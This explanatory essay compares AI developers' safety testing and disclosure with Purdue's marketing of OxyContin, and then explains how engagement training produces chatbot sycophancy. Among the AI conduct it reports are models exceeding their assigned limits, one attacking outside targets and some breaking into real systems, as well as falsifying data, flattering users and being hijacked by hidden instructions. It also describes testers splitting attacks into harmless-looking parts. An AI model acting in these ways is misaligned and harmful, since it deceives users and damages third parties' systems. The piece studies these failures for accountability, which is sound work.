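Anthropic also discounted one threshold after its model had reached it. In a simulated political influence campaign, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because models now score too high for the test to distinguish between them, and because the targets of the campaign were simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but the second applies just as much to a reassuring score. If a developer questions a test's realism only when the result is bad, the threshold can't restrain the developer. The card does not show that Anthropic would have accepted a low score without question, but nobody outside the company had the power to decide how to treat the result.

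A developer can also change what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as the erosion of a voluntary system before governments have built a lasting replacement.

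### Wording the result

In its summary, Anthropic writes that the model gave undesirable responses to harmful single messages "somewhat more often" than recent Claude models. The card's percentages are for harmless replies, so subtracting them from 100 makes the size of the change easier to see.

| Model | Failures on the API | Failures on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |
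| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.91% | not offered |

On the API, the new model failed between 46% and 83% more often than the four earlier ones, though its share of harmless replies was only about two percentage points lower. Anthropic says it grades strictly, and that many of the replies it counted as failures discouraged drug use but included practical detail. Even so, "somewhat more often" is a mild description of these figures. But Anthropic did report the decline in its summary, and it published the numbers needed to check the wording.

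OpenAI made a broader claim when it released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) said the model "is better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it keeps more closely to what its users and developers intend. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the full system card to explain that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The overview had not included this caveat, and because many more people read a launch announcement than a system card, most of them will not see it. However, the overview did disclose an unfavorable finding, that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

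### Hiring outside testers

Anthropic contracted several organisations to try to get past Fable 5.1's safeguards against hacking. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on the task, sent more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible breaches. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that its policy allowed what the model had done. In one case the model had found and repaired a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into parts that looked harmless, and four of those attempts produced a working attack with help from a second, weaker AI model.

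Anthropic may well have been right, since many ordinary programming tasks look the same as steps in an attack. But Anthropic was the client, and it decided whether its contractor's findings counted against its own product. Other experts can at least read the published account and disagree.

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers usually give outsiders access to non-public information under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI models, so they know these contracts at first hand, but their employers would also gain from a larger market for audits.

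A short testing period can limit what an outside evaluator learns. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo warned that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, partly because the testing period was short. OpenAI published that warning in the model's system card.

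### What zero failures can prove

Developers often report that a model passed every test of some kind. How much this proves depends on the number of tests. Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of conversations. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large.

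The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were above this bound, the chance of seeing at least one failure in the tests would be more than 95%.

| Tests passed without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion similar conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150,000 |
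| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

Apollo's testing of Astra reached the third row. Apollo ran the falsification task another 20,000 times with prompts that explained the harm inaccurate data would cause, and found no false labels. The bound is an upper limit, so the true rate could be far lower or zero.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but safety tests often resemble one another. Anthropic's new test for covert influence campaigns has 16 scenarios, with 10 conversations each. If a model passed all 160 conversations and they were independent, the upper bound would be 1.9%. If the 10 conversations from each scenario always succeeded or failed together, there would effectively be only 16 tests, and the bound would be 17%. The true figure is probably in between. The bound also assumes that the grader detects every failure, and it doubles if the grader misses half of them.

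Real use can be worse than the bound suggests, because the bound covers only conversations like those in the test. In Anthropic's child-safety tests on the API, for example, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 99.90% of harmful single messages but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of longer conversations. The two tests use different grading, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is too large to ignore. On claude.ai, the model behaved appropriately throughout all the longer conversations.

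Determined users also try repeatedly to misuse a model. If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of working, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts in some of its tests. The security company Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 tries would take control of Astra through hidden malicious instructions in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

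Other differences make ordinary use safer than the tests. OpenAI builds some of its tests from conversations that earlier models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use. It also tried to imitate ordinary use by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with Astra in place of the original model. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them, or 0.063%, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such behaviour is very rare, as OpenAI says, but at Astra's rate a billion tasks would produce about 630,000 serious cases.

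### What developers leave out

Companies have released some models before publishing a system card, or without one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model, as TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). These cases show that companies could delay or skip the report when they chose to, but not how often this happens or whether the companies also skipped the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both published cards on release day for the September 2026 models.

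*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured disclosure more systematically, scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator records whether a company has published a particular piece of information, such as the sources of its training data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, because the researchers revised the indicators and added companies. They also collected the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, that had not submitted a report. Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, which shows that a company can sell AI and disclose a great deal about it.

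Most companies publish safety evaluations, but Wan and colleagues found that these evaluations often include too little detail for an outsider to repeat them. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. This omission is serious because a model trained on the test questions can score well by reproducing memorized answers.

A company can also run many tests and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competing developer, and the site's operators disputed the paper's charge of unfairness.

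Reporting only the best score from many versions of a model raises the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company submits 27 models whose true score is 1,300, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 1,320 on average, and readers who see only that score will think the model is about 20 points better than it is.

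The same model can score very differently depending on the harness, the software that connects it to a test. ARC Prize, which runs a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3, measured GPT-6 Astra at 63% in one setup and 99% in another, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI advertised the 99% on its launch page. That figure is not dishonest, because customers also use models through such software, but it measures the model and the harness together.

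### Who pays for the benchmark

OpenAI also advertised on its launch page a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems run by the research group Epoch AI. Vellum, an AI software company, notes beside the scores that OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record result on the benchmark. Some mathematicians who wrote problems did not know that OpenAI was paying, and Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open. Epoch also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

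Exclusive access could help a company even if it kept that promise, because it could still use the problems to decide which methods work best. But access probably explains little of the recent progress. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on the same tier by OpenAI's own figures, although Anthropic had no such access. Astra scored 97.6%. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap of about 10 points, if any, comes from familiarity with the test rather than better mathematics.

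A company funded the FrontierMath test, got privileged access to it and then used the result in its advertising, while the people who wrote the questions were poorly informed. FrontierMath measures ability rather than safety, and nobody has shown that a developer influenced a safety benchmark in this way.

### How outside reviewers grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, so it excludes the September system cards. Seven reviewers graded the companies in six areas using 37 indicators. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists overall scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where 4.0 is an A. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

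The Future of Life Institute gave no company a grade above C+ for risk assessment, which includes safety evaluations. Its highest grade for sharing information was a B+. The reviewers praised OpenAI for its broad testing and its work with outside testers, but found that even fairly complete safety policies sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

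These grades are informed opinions. The reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The institute also campaigns for tighter control of AI, and in 2023 organised an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. The index is most useful for its specific findings, such as the weakened pledges, which readers can check against the companies' documents.

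### Findings that went against the developer

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, designed its own test of whether GPT-6 Astra would respect the limits of an assignment. It gave the model a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by accident. Other AI models simulated everything outside the exercise, so no attack could reach a real system. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. For instance, it wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented identities to get the code accepted. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

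OpenAI had run a related test itself. It placed vulnerable services next to very hard hacking problems, checked whether Astra would attack them to get the answer, and recorded no attacks. OpenAI cautioned that this was limited evidence about other tasks. That caution was justified, because AISI, an outside body, ran its own test and found a behaviour that OpenAI's result had given no sign of. OpenAI then published the finding in its system card.

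OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October 2026, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company gave up a launch in a highly competitive market, so its tests were clearly more than a publicity exercise. But it had set the standard itself and could have lowered it.

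Anthropic reported failures that had consequences outside the company. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic cited such incidents as its reason for raising its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, from "very low" to "low".

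Some alarming disclosures can make a model more attractive to customers. When OpenAI reports that Astra has reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, it also tells customers that the model is extremely capable. Customers have no reason to want a model that deceives them or breaks into other people's systems, so reports of such behaviour are better evidence that a developer is willing to publish bad news.

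### How closely this matches the opioid record

OxyContin's label implied a lower risk of abuse, although no study of the drug supported this. The equivalent in AI would be a published safety claim with no evaluation behind it. This is *not shown* for the main claims in Anthropic's and OpenAI's September cards, because both companies describe the tests they relied on. A lesser fault is *documented*. OpenAI announced better alignment in stronger terms than its tests could support, and added the necessary caution to the card six days later. Developers that publish little are harder to judge, because a missing card could mean either that the company ran no tests or that it didn't report them.

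Selective reporting is documented for scores that measure ability, as with the private model versions on Chatbot Arena. It resembles an enriched-enrolment trial, which leaves out patients who drop out early, except that readers can learn from the trial's published design that those patients existed. It has not been shown that a frontier developer ran a safety evaluation, disliked the result and hid it. But Wan and colleagues measured a low level of disclosure, so outsiders would have trouble detecting this if it happened.

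Sponsor-controlled testing is *documented* in AI developers' own reports, as it was for opioid trials. This control does not prove that the results are wrong, and the AISI findings show that a developer will sometimes publish what an outsider discovers. No federal agency has to approve the evidence before a model's release, but AI testing has the advantage of speed over drug testing. Measuring addiction among opioid patients took researchers a year of follow-up, while anyone can buy access to a newly released model and begin testing it the same day. However, outsiders cannot buy versions without safeguards, so they still need the developer's permission to find out the worst a model can do.

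## How opioid marketing played down dependence

Many doctors first heard the claims on OxyContin's label from a sales representative. Purdue had 318 sales positions for the drug in 1996 and 671 by 2000, and its partner Abbott Laboratories provided at least 300 more people a year to promote it to hospitals, surgeons and anaesthetists. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, described how this sales force worked in *OxyContin Abuse and Diversion and Efforts to Address the Problem* (2003), after interviewing Purdue officials, sales representatives and some of the drug's heaviest prescribers.

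### How Purdue chose its doctors

Purdue needed a new product because its slow-release morphine, MS Contin, was about to face generic competition. Arteaga and Barone (2025), in *Republican Support and Economic Hardship*, trace the company's strategy through court records. Purdue first wanted doctors to prescribe OxyContin to patients who would otherwise have started on MS Contin, the standard drug for cancer pain. It then wanted to expand into the much larger market for other pain, where doctors rarely used strong opioids because they feared addiction.

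Data companies buy prescription records from pharmacies and sell drug makers reports on what individual doctors prescribe. Alpert, Evans and colleagues found in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (2021) that Purdue used such data to rank doctors, and that its budget plans directed the sales force to the top 10% to 30%. Each representative kept a list of 105 to 140 doctors and visited each one every three or four weeks. The combined lists grew from 33,400–44,500 doctors in 1996 to 70,500–94,000 in 2000.

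This kind of targeting reinforces itself, because a doctor who prescribes more after a visit rises in the ranking and gets more visits. The same data could have helped Purdue spot doctors who were prescribing recklessly, but according to GAO, the company did not start using it for that until October 2002.

Purdue also told its representatives to look for primary care doctors who could widen the market, and by 2003 these doctors made up nearly half of OxyContin's prescribers. The DEA worried that many of them had too little training in treating pain. *Evaluation of the strategies opioid manufacturers used to recruit health professionals*, a study of internal industry documents, found that several companies targeted doctors they thought knew less about treating pain with opioids.

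OxyContin prescriptions for pain other than cancer pain rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to 6.2 million in 2002, and from 73% to 85% of all OxyContin prescriptions. The non-cancer share also rose for other opioids. For Duragesic, a rival company's fentanyl patch, it went from 46% to 72% over the same years. Doctors were becoming more willing to prescribe strong opioids in general. Purdue profited from this change and tried to speed it up by funding more than 20,000 educational programmes about pain between 1996 and mid-2002.

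### Bonuses, speakers and free prescriptions

In 2001 the average Purdue representative earned a salary of $55,000 and a bonus of $71,500, so more than half of their pay depended on sales. The highest bonus was nearly $240,000. As OxyContin sales grew, Purdue raised the quotas, so representatives had to sell more each year to earn the same bonus. Also in 2001, the US Attorney for western Virginia warned Purdue that a bonus could depend on a single doctor's prescribing, and the company limited this. Until then, a representative who reported a suspicious doctor could have lost a large part of their income.

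Purdue also paid doctors to speak to other doctors. In OxyContin's first five years, the company held more than 40 conferences on pain management and public speaking, usually at resorts in places such as Boca Raton, Florida. More than 5,000 doctors, nurses and pharmacists attended, and Purdue paid for their travel, rooms and meals. McDonald and colleagues write that doctors at expenses-paid seminars heard that they should overcome their "opiophobia", or exaggerated fear of opioids.

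Purdue used its conferences to recruit speakers, over 1,000 of whom went on to address colleagues at hospitals and local medical meetings. Purdue told GAO that fewer than 1% of the doctors its representatives called on attended the conferences in any year, but these talks could reach doctors who didn't attend. People tend to take their beliefs from trusted figures in their own circles, according to *Pharmaceutical industry use of key opinion leaders to market prescription opioids*, so a respected colleague could persuade doctors who distrusted salespeople.

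From 1998 to 2001, representatives also gave doctors coupons that patients could exchange for free OxyContin. The early coupons covered 30 days and the later ones seven, and patients redeemed about 34,000 of them. Patients who take an opioid every day for a month may have withdrawal symptoms when they stop. Free trials are a common way to sell drugs, and the makers of two rival opioids also offered coupons.

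By the DEA's analysis, Purdue spent about 6 to 12 times as much promoting OxyContin in its first six years as it had spent on MS Contin over the same stage. GAO reports the following growth:

| Year | Purdue sales posts | OxyContin sales | Prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 318 | $45 million | 317,000 |
| 1997 | 319 | $125 million | 924,000 |
| 1998 | 377 | $286 million | 1.9 million |
| 1999 | 471 | $555 million | 3.5 million |
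| 2000 | 671 | $982 million | 5.9 million |
| 2001 | 766 | $1,355 million | 7.2 million |
| 2002 | 767 | $1,537 million | 7.2 million |

Van Zee (2009), in *The promotion and marketing of oxycontin*, puts sales slightly higher, at $48 million in 1996 and $1.1 billion in 2000. By either count, OxyContin's annual sales grew more than twentyfold in four years.

Purdue defended its marketing as appropriate, and a spokesman told The Washington Times (2003) that the company had never promoted OxyContin for mild pain. That denial does not address the complaint that Purdue pushed the drug too early and for too many conditions. In May 2000, the FDA had objected to a journal advertisement that suggested OxyContin as a first treatment for osteoarthritis pain without substantial evidence.

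### What doctors heard about the risk

To counter fears of addiction, Purdue used a 1998 promotional video in which a physician said that opioids had been shown to cause addiction in less than 1% of patients. The figure came from hospital records and the recollections of burn-unit staff. Purdue gave doctors 15,000 copies of the video. A second video, meant partly for waiting rooms, repeated the claim in 1999. The FDA told GAO that the claim was unsubstantiated. According to The Flaw's *From Individual Failing to Corporate Crisis*, several patients who appeared in Purdue's promotional materials later became addicted to OxyContin.

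A risk below 1% made addiction look like a rare side effect that a family doctor might never see. The figure did not cover physical dependence, so a doctor could believe it and still have many patients who could not stop the drug without becoming ill.

The label's sentence about reduced abuse liability also reassured doctors because the FDA had approved the label. A doctor who would discount a salesman's opinion had much less reason to doubt the official prescribing information.

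Purdue's other main selling point was 12-hour relief. Sales representatives described dosing as "the hard way versus the easy way," meaning a pill every few hours or OxyContin twice a day. Fewer doses and an unbroken night's sleep are real benefits, but OxyContin had been no more effective than ordinary oxycodone in the trials. Van Zee notes that *The Medical Letter*, which reviews drugs for doctors, concluded in 2001 that oxycodone had no advantage over suitable doses of other strong opioids.

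Purdue urged doctors to make OxyContin the opioid "to start with and to stay with". That meant prescribing it before trying weaker or shorter-acting opioids, then keeping patients on it daily for months or years. Nobody had shown that the addiction figure held for daily use that long.

### Pseudoaddiction

Some patients on opioids behaved as though they were addicted, asking for a drug by name, using up their tablets early or demanding higher doses. The concept of pseudoaddiction gave doctors another explanation for this behaviour.

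Weissman and Haddox coined the term "pseudoaddiction" in 1989 in a report on one patient. *Pseudoaddiction* (Greene and Chambers, 2015) describes the case in detail. The patient, a 17-year-old with acute leukaemia, was in hospital with pneumonia and chest pain. His doctors first prescribed 5 milligrams of intravenous morphine every four to six hours, as needed, and gave him more over time. Within days he was asking for doses ahead of schedule, requesting particular drugs, and moaning and grimacing until he got them. Weissman and Haddox concluded that he was not addicted and that his doctors had given him too little pain relief, in doses too far apart.

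The 1989 paper "Opioid pseudoaddiction — an iatrogenic syndrome" proposed that undertreated pain could make a patient seem addicted, and that this happened in three stages. The patient first gets too little relief and asks for more. The patient then tries to convince the staff that the pain is real. Finally, both sides lose trust, and the patient becomes angry while the staff avoid the bedside. The paper's remedy was to believe the patient and give enough opioid on time.

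This is a plausible explanation of the boy's behaviour. Cancer patients often need high doses for long periods, and *Opioid Therapy in Cancer Patients and Survivors at Risk of Addiction* warns that inadequate pain relief can be devastating for them. Problems began when other authors applied the idea to chronic pain in general.

Suppose a man with back pain finishes a month's tablets in three weeks and asks for more. A doctor who suspects addiction would ask about his drug use and hesitate to raise the dose, while one who suspects pseudoaddiction would raise it. As he becomes tolerant, the new dose also stops being enough, and the same reasoning supports another increase. Withdrawal causes pain too, so he could truthfully say he takes extra tablets because he hurts. The doctor could therefore treat tolerance and withdrawal, which the drug caused, as reasons to prescribe more of it.

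Supporters of the concept proposed two ways to tell pseudoaddiction from addiction, and both fail in a case like this. One was to ask about the patient's motive. In 2003 Elander and colleagues applied the standard criteria for drug dependence but counted patients who met them as addicted only if their behaviour was unrelated to controlling pain. The pain-adjusted criteria in FDA-ordered study 3033-1 rest on a similar idea. This approach works badly for people who have both chronic pain and an addiction, and studies have found that many people have both.

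The other test was to give the patient more opioid and see whether the behaviour stopped. But people with an addiction also stop seeking a drug, at least for a while, once they have it. The test can therefore give the same result whether the patient is addicted or undertreated.

Greene and Chambers searched the medical literature for evidence and found 224 articles that mentioned pseudoaddiction. None tested whether it exists, and 206 presented the concept as real without discussing it in any depth. Of the 18 that did discuss it in depth, 12 supported it and six cast doubt on it.

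Four of the 12 supportive articles disclosed money from drug companies, compared with none of the six critical ones. These numbers are too small to prove much, because if four of the 18 articles had been funded at random, all four would be supportive about one time in six. Across the whole literature, 22 articles disclosed drug company funding, and nine of those named Purdue. The 1989 report listed no industry support, though Haddox later became a Purdue executive.

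Greene and Chambers counted articles, so they could not tell how many doctors raised a dose because of pseudoaddiction. Some supporters of the concept later regretted how far it had spread. By 2011, Passik and colleagues were writing that doctors had used the term to excuse too many kinds of behaviour in too many kinds of patients.

### Five states with triplicate forms

GAO tried to find out whether the growing supply of OxyContin had led to more abuse, but could not because the data on abuse were unreliable, incomplete and late. Comparing places with heavy and light marketing would be misleading, because Purdue sent its representatives where doctors already prescribed the most opioids. Alpert and colleagues made a better comparison, based on state laws that were much older than OxyContin.

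In 1996, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to prescribe Schedule II drugs on three-part forms. The doctor kept one copy, and the pharmacy kept another and sent the third to a state agency that looked for irregular prescribing. Doctors disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny. As late as 2001, about 42% of California's doctors had not requested the forms and so could not prescribe these drugs.

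Purdue's market researchers held focus groups in 1995 and found that doctors in triplicate states would rarely use OxyContin. They advised that "the product should only be positioned to physicians in non-triplicate states". In the years after the launch, OxyContin distribution per person was more than 50% lower in the five triplicate states than in the rest of the country.

Alpert and colleagues then compared overdose deaths using difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much each group of states changed and so removes any fixed difference between them. Suppose deaths per 100,000 people rise from 6 to 9 in the triplicate states and from 4 to 13 elsewhere. The increases are 3 and 9, so the estimated effect of greater exposure to OxyContin is 9 − 3 = 6 additional deaths per 100,000.

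This comparison is valid only if overdose rates in the two groups of states would have followed parallel paths without OxyContin. Nobody can observe that directly, but the rates had moved almost in parallel from 1983 to 1995. The triplicate states started with the higher rate, but the other states overtook them within a few years of OxyContin's launch.

Between 1996 and 2017, the non-triplicate states averaged 12.32 overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year. Alpert and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 4.21 lower if these states had been triplicate states when OxyContin arrived, a reduction of 34% for all drugs. For opioids alone, the estimated reduction is 45%. The gap was widest after 2010, when most of the deaths involved illegal drugs. This fits earlier research in which people who had misused OxyContin switched to heroin after Purdue made the tablets harder to crush.

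A general difference between the states is unlikely to explain the gap, because the distribution of hydrocodone per person was nearly identical in the two groups throughout. Hydrocodone, the opioid in Vicodin, was in a lower schedule until 2014, so doctors could prescribe it without the triplicate form.

### Marketing or paperwork?

The forms may have taught doctors to be careful with opioids, but evidence from Indiana and Michigan suggests that this caution would not have kept deaths down without Purdue's marketing choices. Both states had used triplicate forms but dropped them in 1994, two years before the launch. In 1995 their doctors still prescribed about as little oxycodone as doctors in the five triplicate states, yet after 1996 their overdose deaths followed almost the same path as in states that had never used the forms.

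Alpert and colleagues conclude that marketing was the main cause. They have good evidence against a lasting culture of caution, though it comes from only two states, Indiana and Michigan. Their evidence is weaker on how much marketing and paperwork each mattered in the first years, because the five triplicate states still required their forms then, while Indiana and Michigan no longer did. They also had no state-by-state figures for Purdue's early marketing, so they relied on payments to doctors between 2013 and 2016, which were 44% to 71% higher per person in the non-triplicate states.

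The larger weakness is that there were only five triplicate states, four of them among the biggest in the country. With so few, an unrelated event in one or two large states could produce a gap that looks like an effect of OxyContin. Ordinary statistical methods also understate the uncertainty in such results, so Alpert and colleagues used a method that gives wider margins of error. The result held when they dropped each state in turn, and when they compared the four big triplicate states with Florida, Pennsylvania, Ohio and Michigan. They also labelled random sets of five other states as "triplicate", and no set produced a gap as large as the real one.

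Alpert and colleagues also calculated that OxyContin explains 79% of the rise in the national overdose death rate since 1996. This figure is much less certain than the 34%. Doctors in triplicate states also prescribed OxyContin, though less of it, so the calculation extrapolates to a country without the drug, which nobody has observed.

*The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (2021) objects that research centred on OxyContin leaves out generic oxycodone, which other companies sold. Using records of individual shipments, it finds that heroin deaths rose after 2010 in areas with high exposure to generic oxycodone, but not in areas with high exposure to OxyContin. But Alpert and colleagues found that the gap between states was larger for oxycodone as a whole than for OxyContin alone, which they attribute to Purdue's campaign to normalise strong opioids. If they are right, Purdue's marketing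 also increased sales of other companies' pills, and the triplicate comparison counts the resulting deaths as an effect of OxyContin's launch, though it cannot show which company's pills people took.

### Supply and despair

The main rival explanation is economic. In 2015 the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton documented rising deaths from overdoses, suicide and alcoholic liver disease among middle-aged white Americans, especially those with less education. They later called these "deaths of despair". *Deaths of despair in England, 2014–2022* summarises the theory that people turned to drink, drugs or suicide after factories closed, wages stagnated and working-class communities lost status and purpose. On this view, OxyContin met an existing demand, and people would have turned to something else without it.

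Several studies link opioid deaths to economic hardship. *Prescription opioids and economic hardship in France* cites American research that ties these deaths to rising unemployment and the decline of manufacturing. One study, by Venkataramani and colleagues, found more opioid deaths where car plants had closed. In Route Fifty's *Why Opioids Are ‘An Everything Problem’* (2020), the drug-policy researcher Keith Humphreys said that the study should also have examined deaths from alcohol and suicide. Venkataramani replied that there were too few of these deaths to include, and that he lacked the data to measure the local supply of opioids. Without that measurement, the study cannot show whether plant closures would have led to as many deaths in places with few pills.

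Alpert and colleagues used their comparison of states to test whether despair explained the rise in overdose deaths. If despair had grown faster in the non-triplicate states for reasons unrelated to OxyContin, suicides and alcohol deaths should have jumped there after 1996, as overdose deaths did. Both were already rising faster in those states before OxyContin's launch, and neither followed the pattern of overdose deaths afterward.

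Arteaga and Barone compare local areas within states, which avoids the problem of having only five states. Because Purdue began with the cancer market, they used an area's cancer deaths in 1996 as a stand-in for how much early marketing it received. Areas with more cancer deaths had shown no unusual trend in drug deaths before the launch. By 2012, in areas with cancer deaths one standard deviation higher, opioid prescribing had risen by an extra amount equal to about 51% of its earlier average, and prescription-opioid deaths by an extra 101% of theirs.

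 The result survived when they controlled for Chinese imports, the North American Free Trade Agreement, recessions, factory robots and deaths of despair.

Their work also raises the possibility that the epidemic caused some of the poverty that researchers find alongside opioid deaths. By 2020, the areas with more exposure to opioid marketing had more people on food assistance and disability benefits.

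In *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis*, Powell (2025) repeated the triplicate comparison for separate groups, with data up to 2020. Greater exposure to OxyContin's launch added 13.5 overdose deaths a year per 100,000 people among adults who had never attended college, and 2.7 among those who had. In the triplicate states, the gap between the two groups barely grew until fentanyl arrived. Low education made people far more vulnerable once the pills were plentiful, but it did not produce the early surge in deaths on its own.

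Despair alone does not easily explain the racial difference in overdose deaths. Black Americans have long had worse economic prospects than white Americans, yet between 1995 and 2009 their overdose death rate rose by 1.4 per 100,000, compared with 13.0 for white Americans. Powell concludes that the increase in supply was necessary for the additional deaths, and that despair may have made its effects worse. A trade study described in The New Republic's *The Populist Approach to the Opioid Crisis Can Save Millions of Lives* is consistent with this conclusion. Losing 1,000 jobs to trade was associated with a 2.3% rise in an area's overdose deaths, but an 11.3% rise where fentanyl was in the drug supply.

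Opioid supply also grew for reasons other than Purdue's sales visits. NBER's *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic* summarises research on counties where many people received disability benefits, a sign of widespread chronic pain. Doctors there prescribed more opioids from the mid-1990s, and drug deaths then rose, even in counties that saw little OxyContin marketing. The new approach to treating pain was evidently dangerous in its own right. Purdue had helped to spread that approach through courses and paid speakers, and a count of local sales visits would not include their influence.

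## How chatbots are tuned for engagement and sold as safe

Purdue bought prescription records to learn which doctors responded to its sales visits. A chatbot developer gets the same kind of information from the product itself, because it can see whether users liked an answer, how long they stayed and whether they came back the next day. The developer can use these measures of engagement to train its model and to decide which version to release. Both uses can reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when this sacrifices the truth or the users' interests.

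### From a thumbs-up to a flattering model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is one of the clearest public accounts of this training. The company takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, OpenAI scores the answers with several reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

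The result depends on how much weight each signal carries. In an invented example, someone shows a chatbot a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.80 on the developer's main signal and 0.55 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.60 and 0.90. If approval has weight *w*, the total score is (1 − *w*) × main signal + *w* × approval.

| | Total if approval counts for 10% | Total if approval counts for 50% |
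|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.775 | 0.675 |
| Flattering answer | 0.630 | 0.750 |

The flattering answer scores higher once approval carries more than about 36% of the weight. Over many thousands of prompts, the model learns a general habit of agreeing, even if nobody at the company wants a flattering model.

Companies also use A/B tests to choose between finished versions of a model. They give a new version to a small group of users and compare their ratings and habits with those of people using the old one. If people return more often to the more agreeable version, a company has a reason to release it, and that version's users then supply the ratings for the next round of training.

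Neither step is likely to catch harm that appears later. If a chatbot encourages a man to break with his brother, he may click the thumbs-up that evening and regret the break for years.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI went through this sequence with an update to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the episode for the New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one of these versions, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day.

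The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, talks to each new version before release and judges whether it feels right. A member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH felt off because it pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and praised users in over-the-top language.

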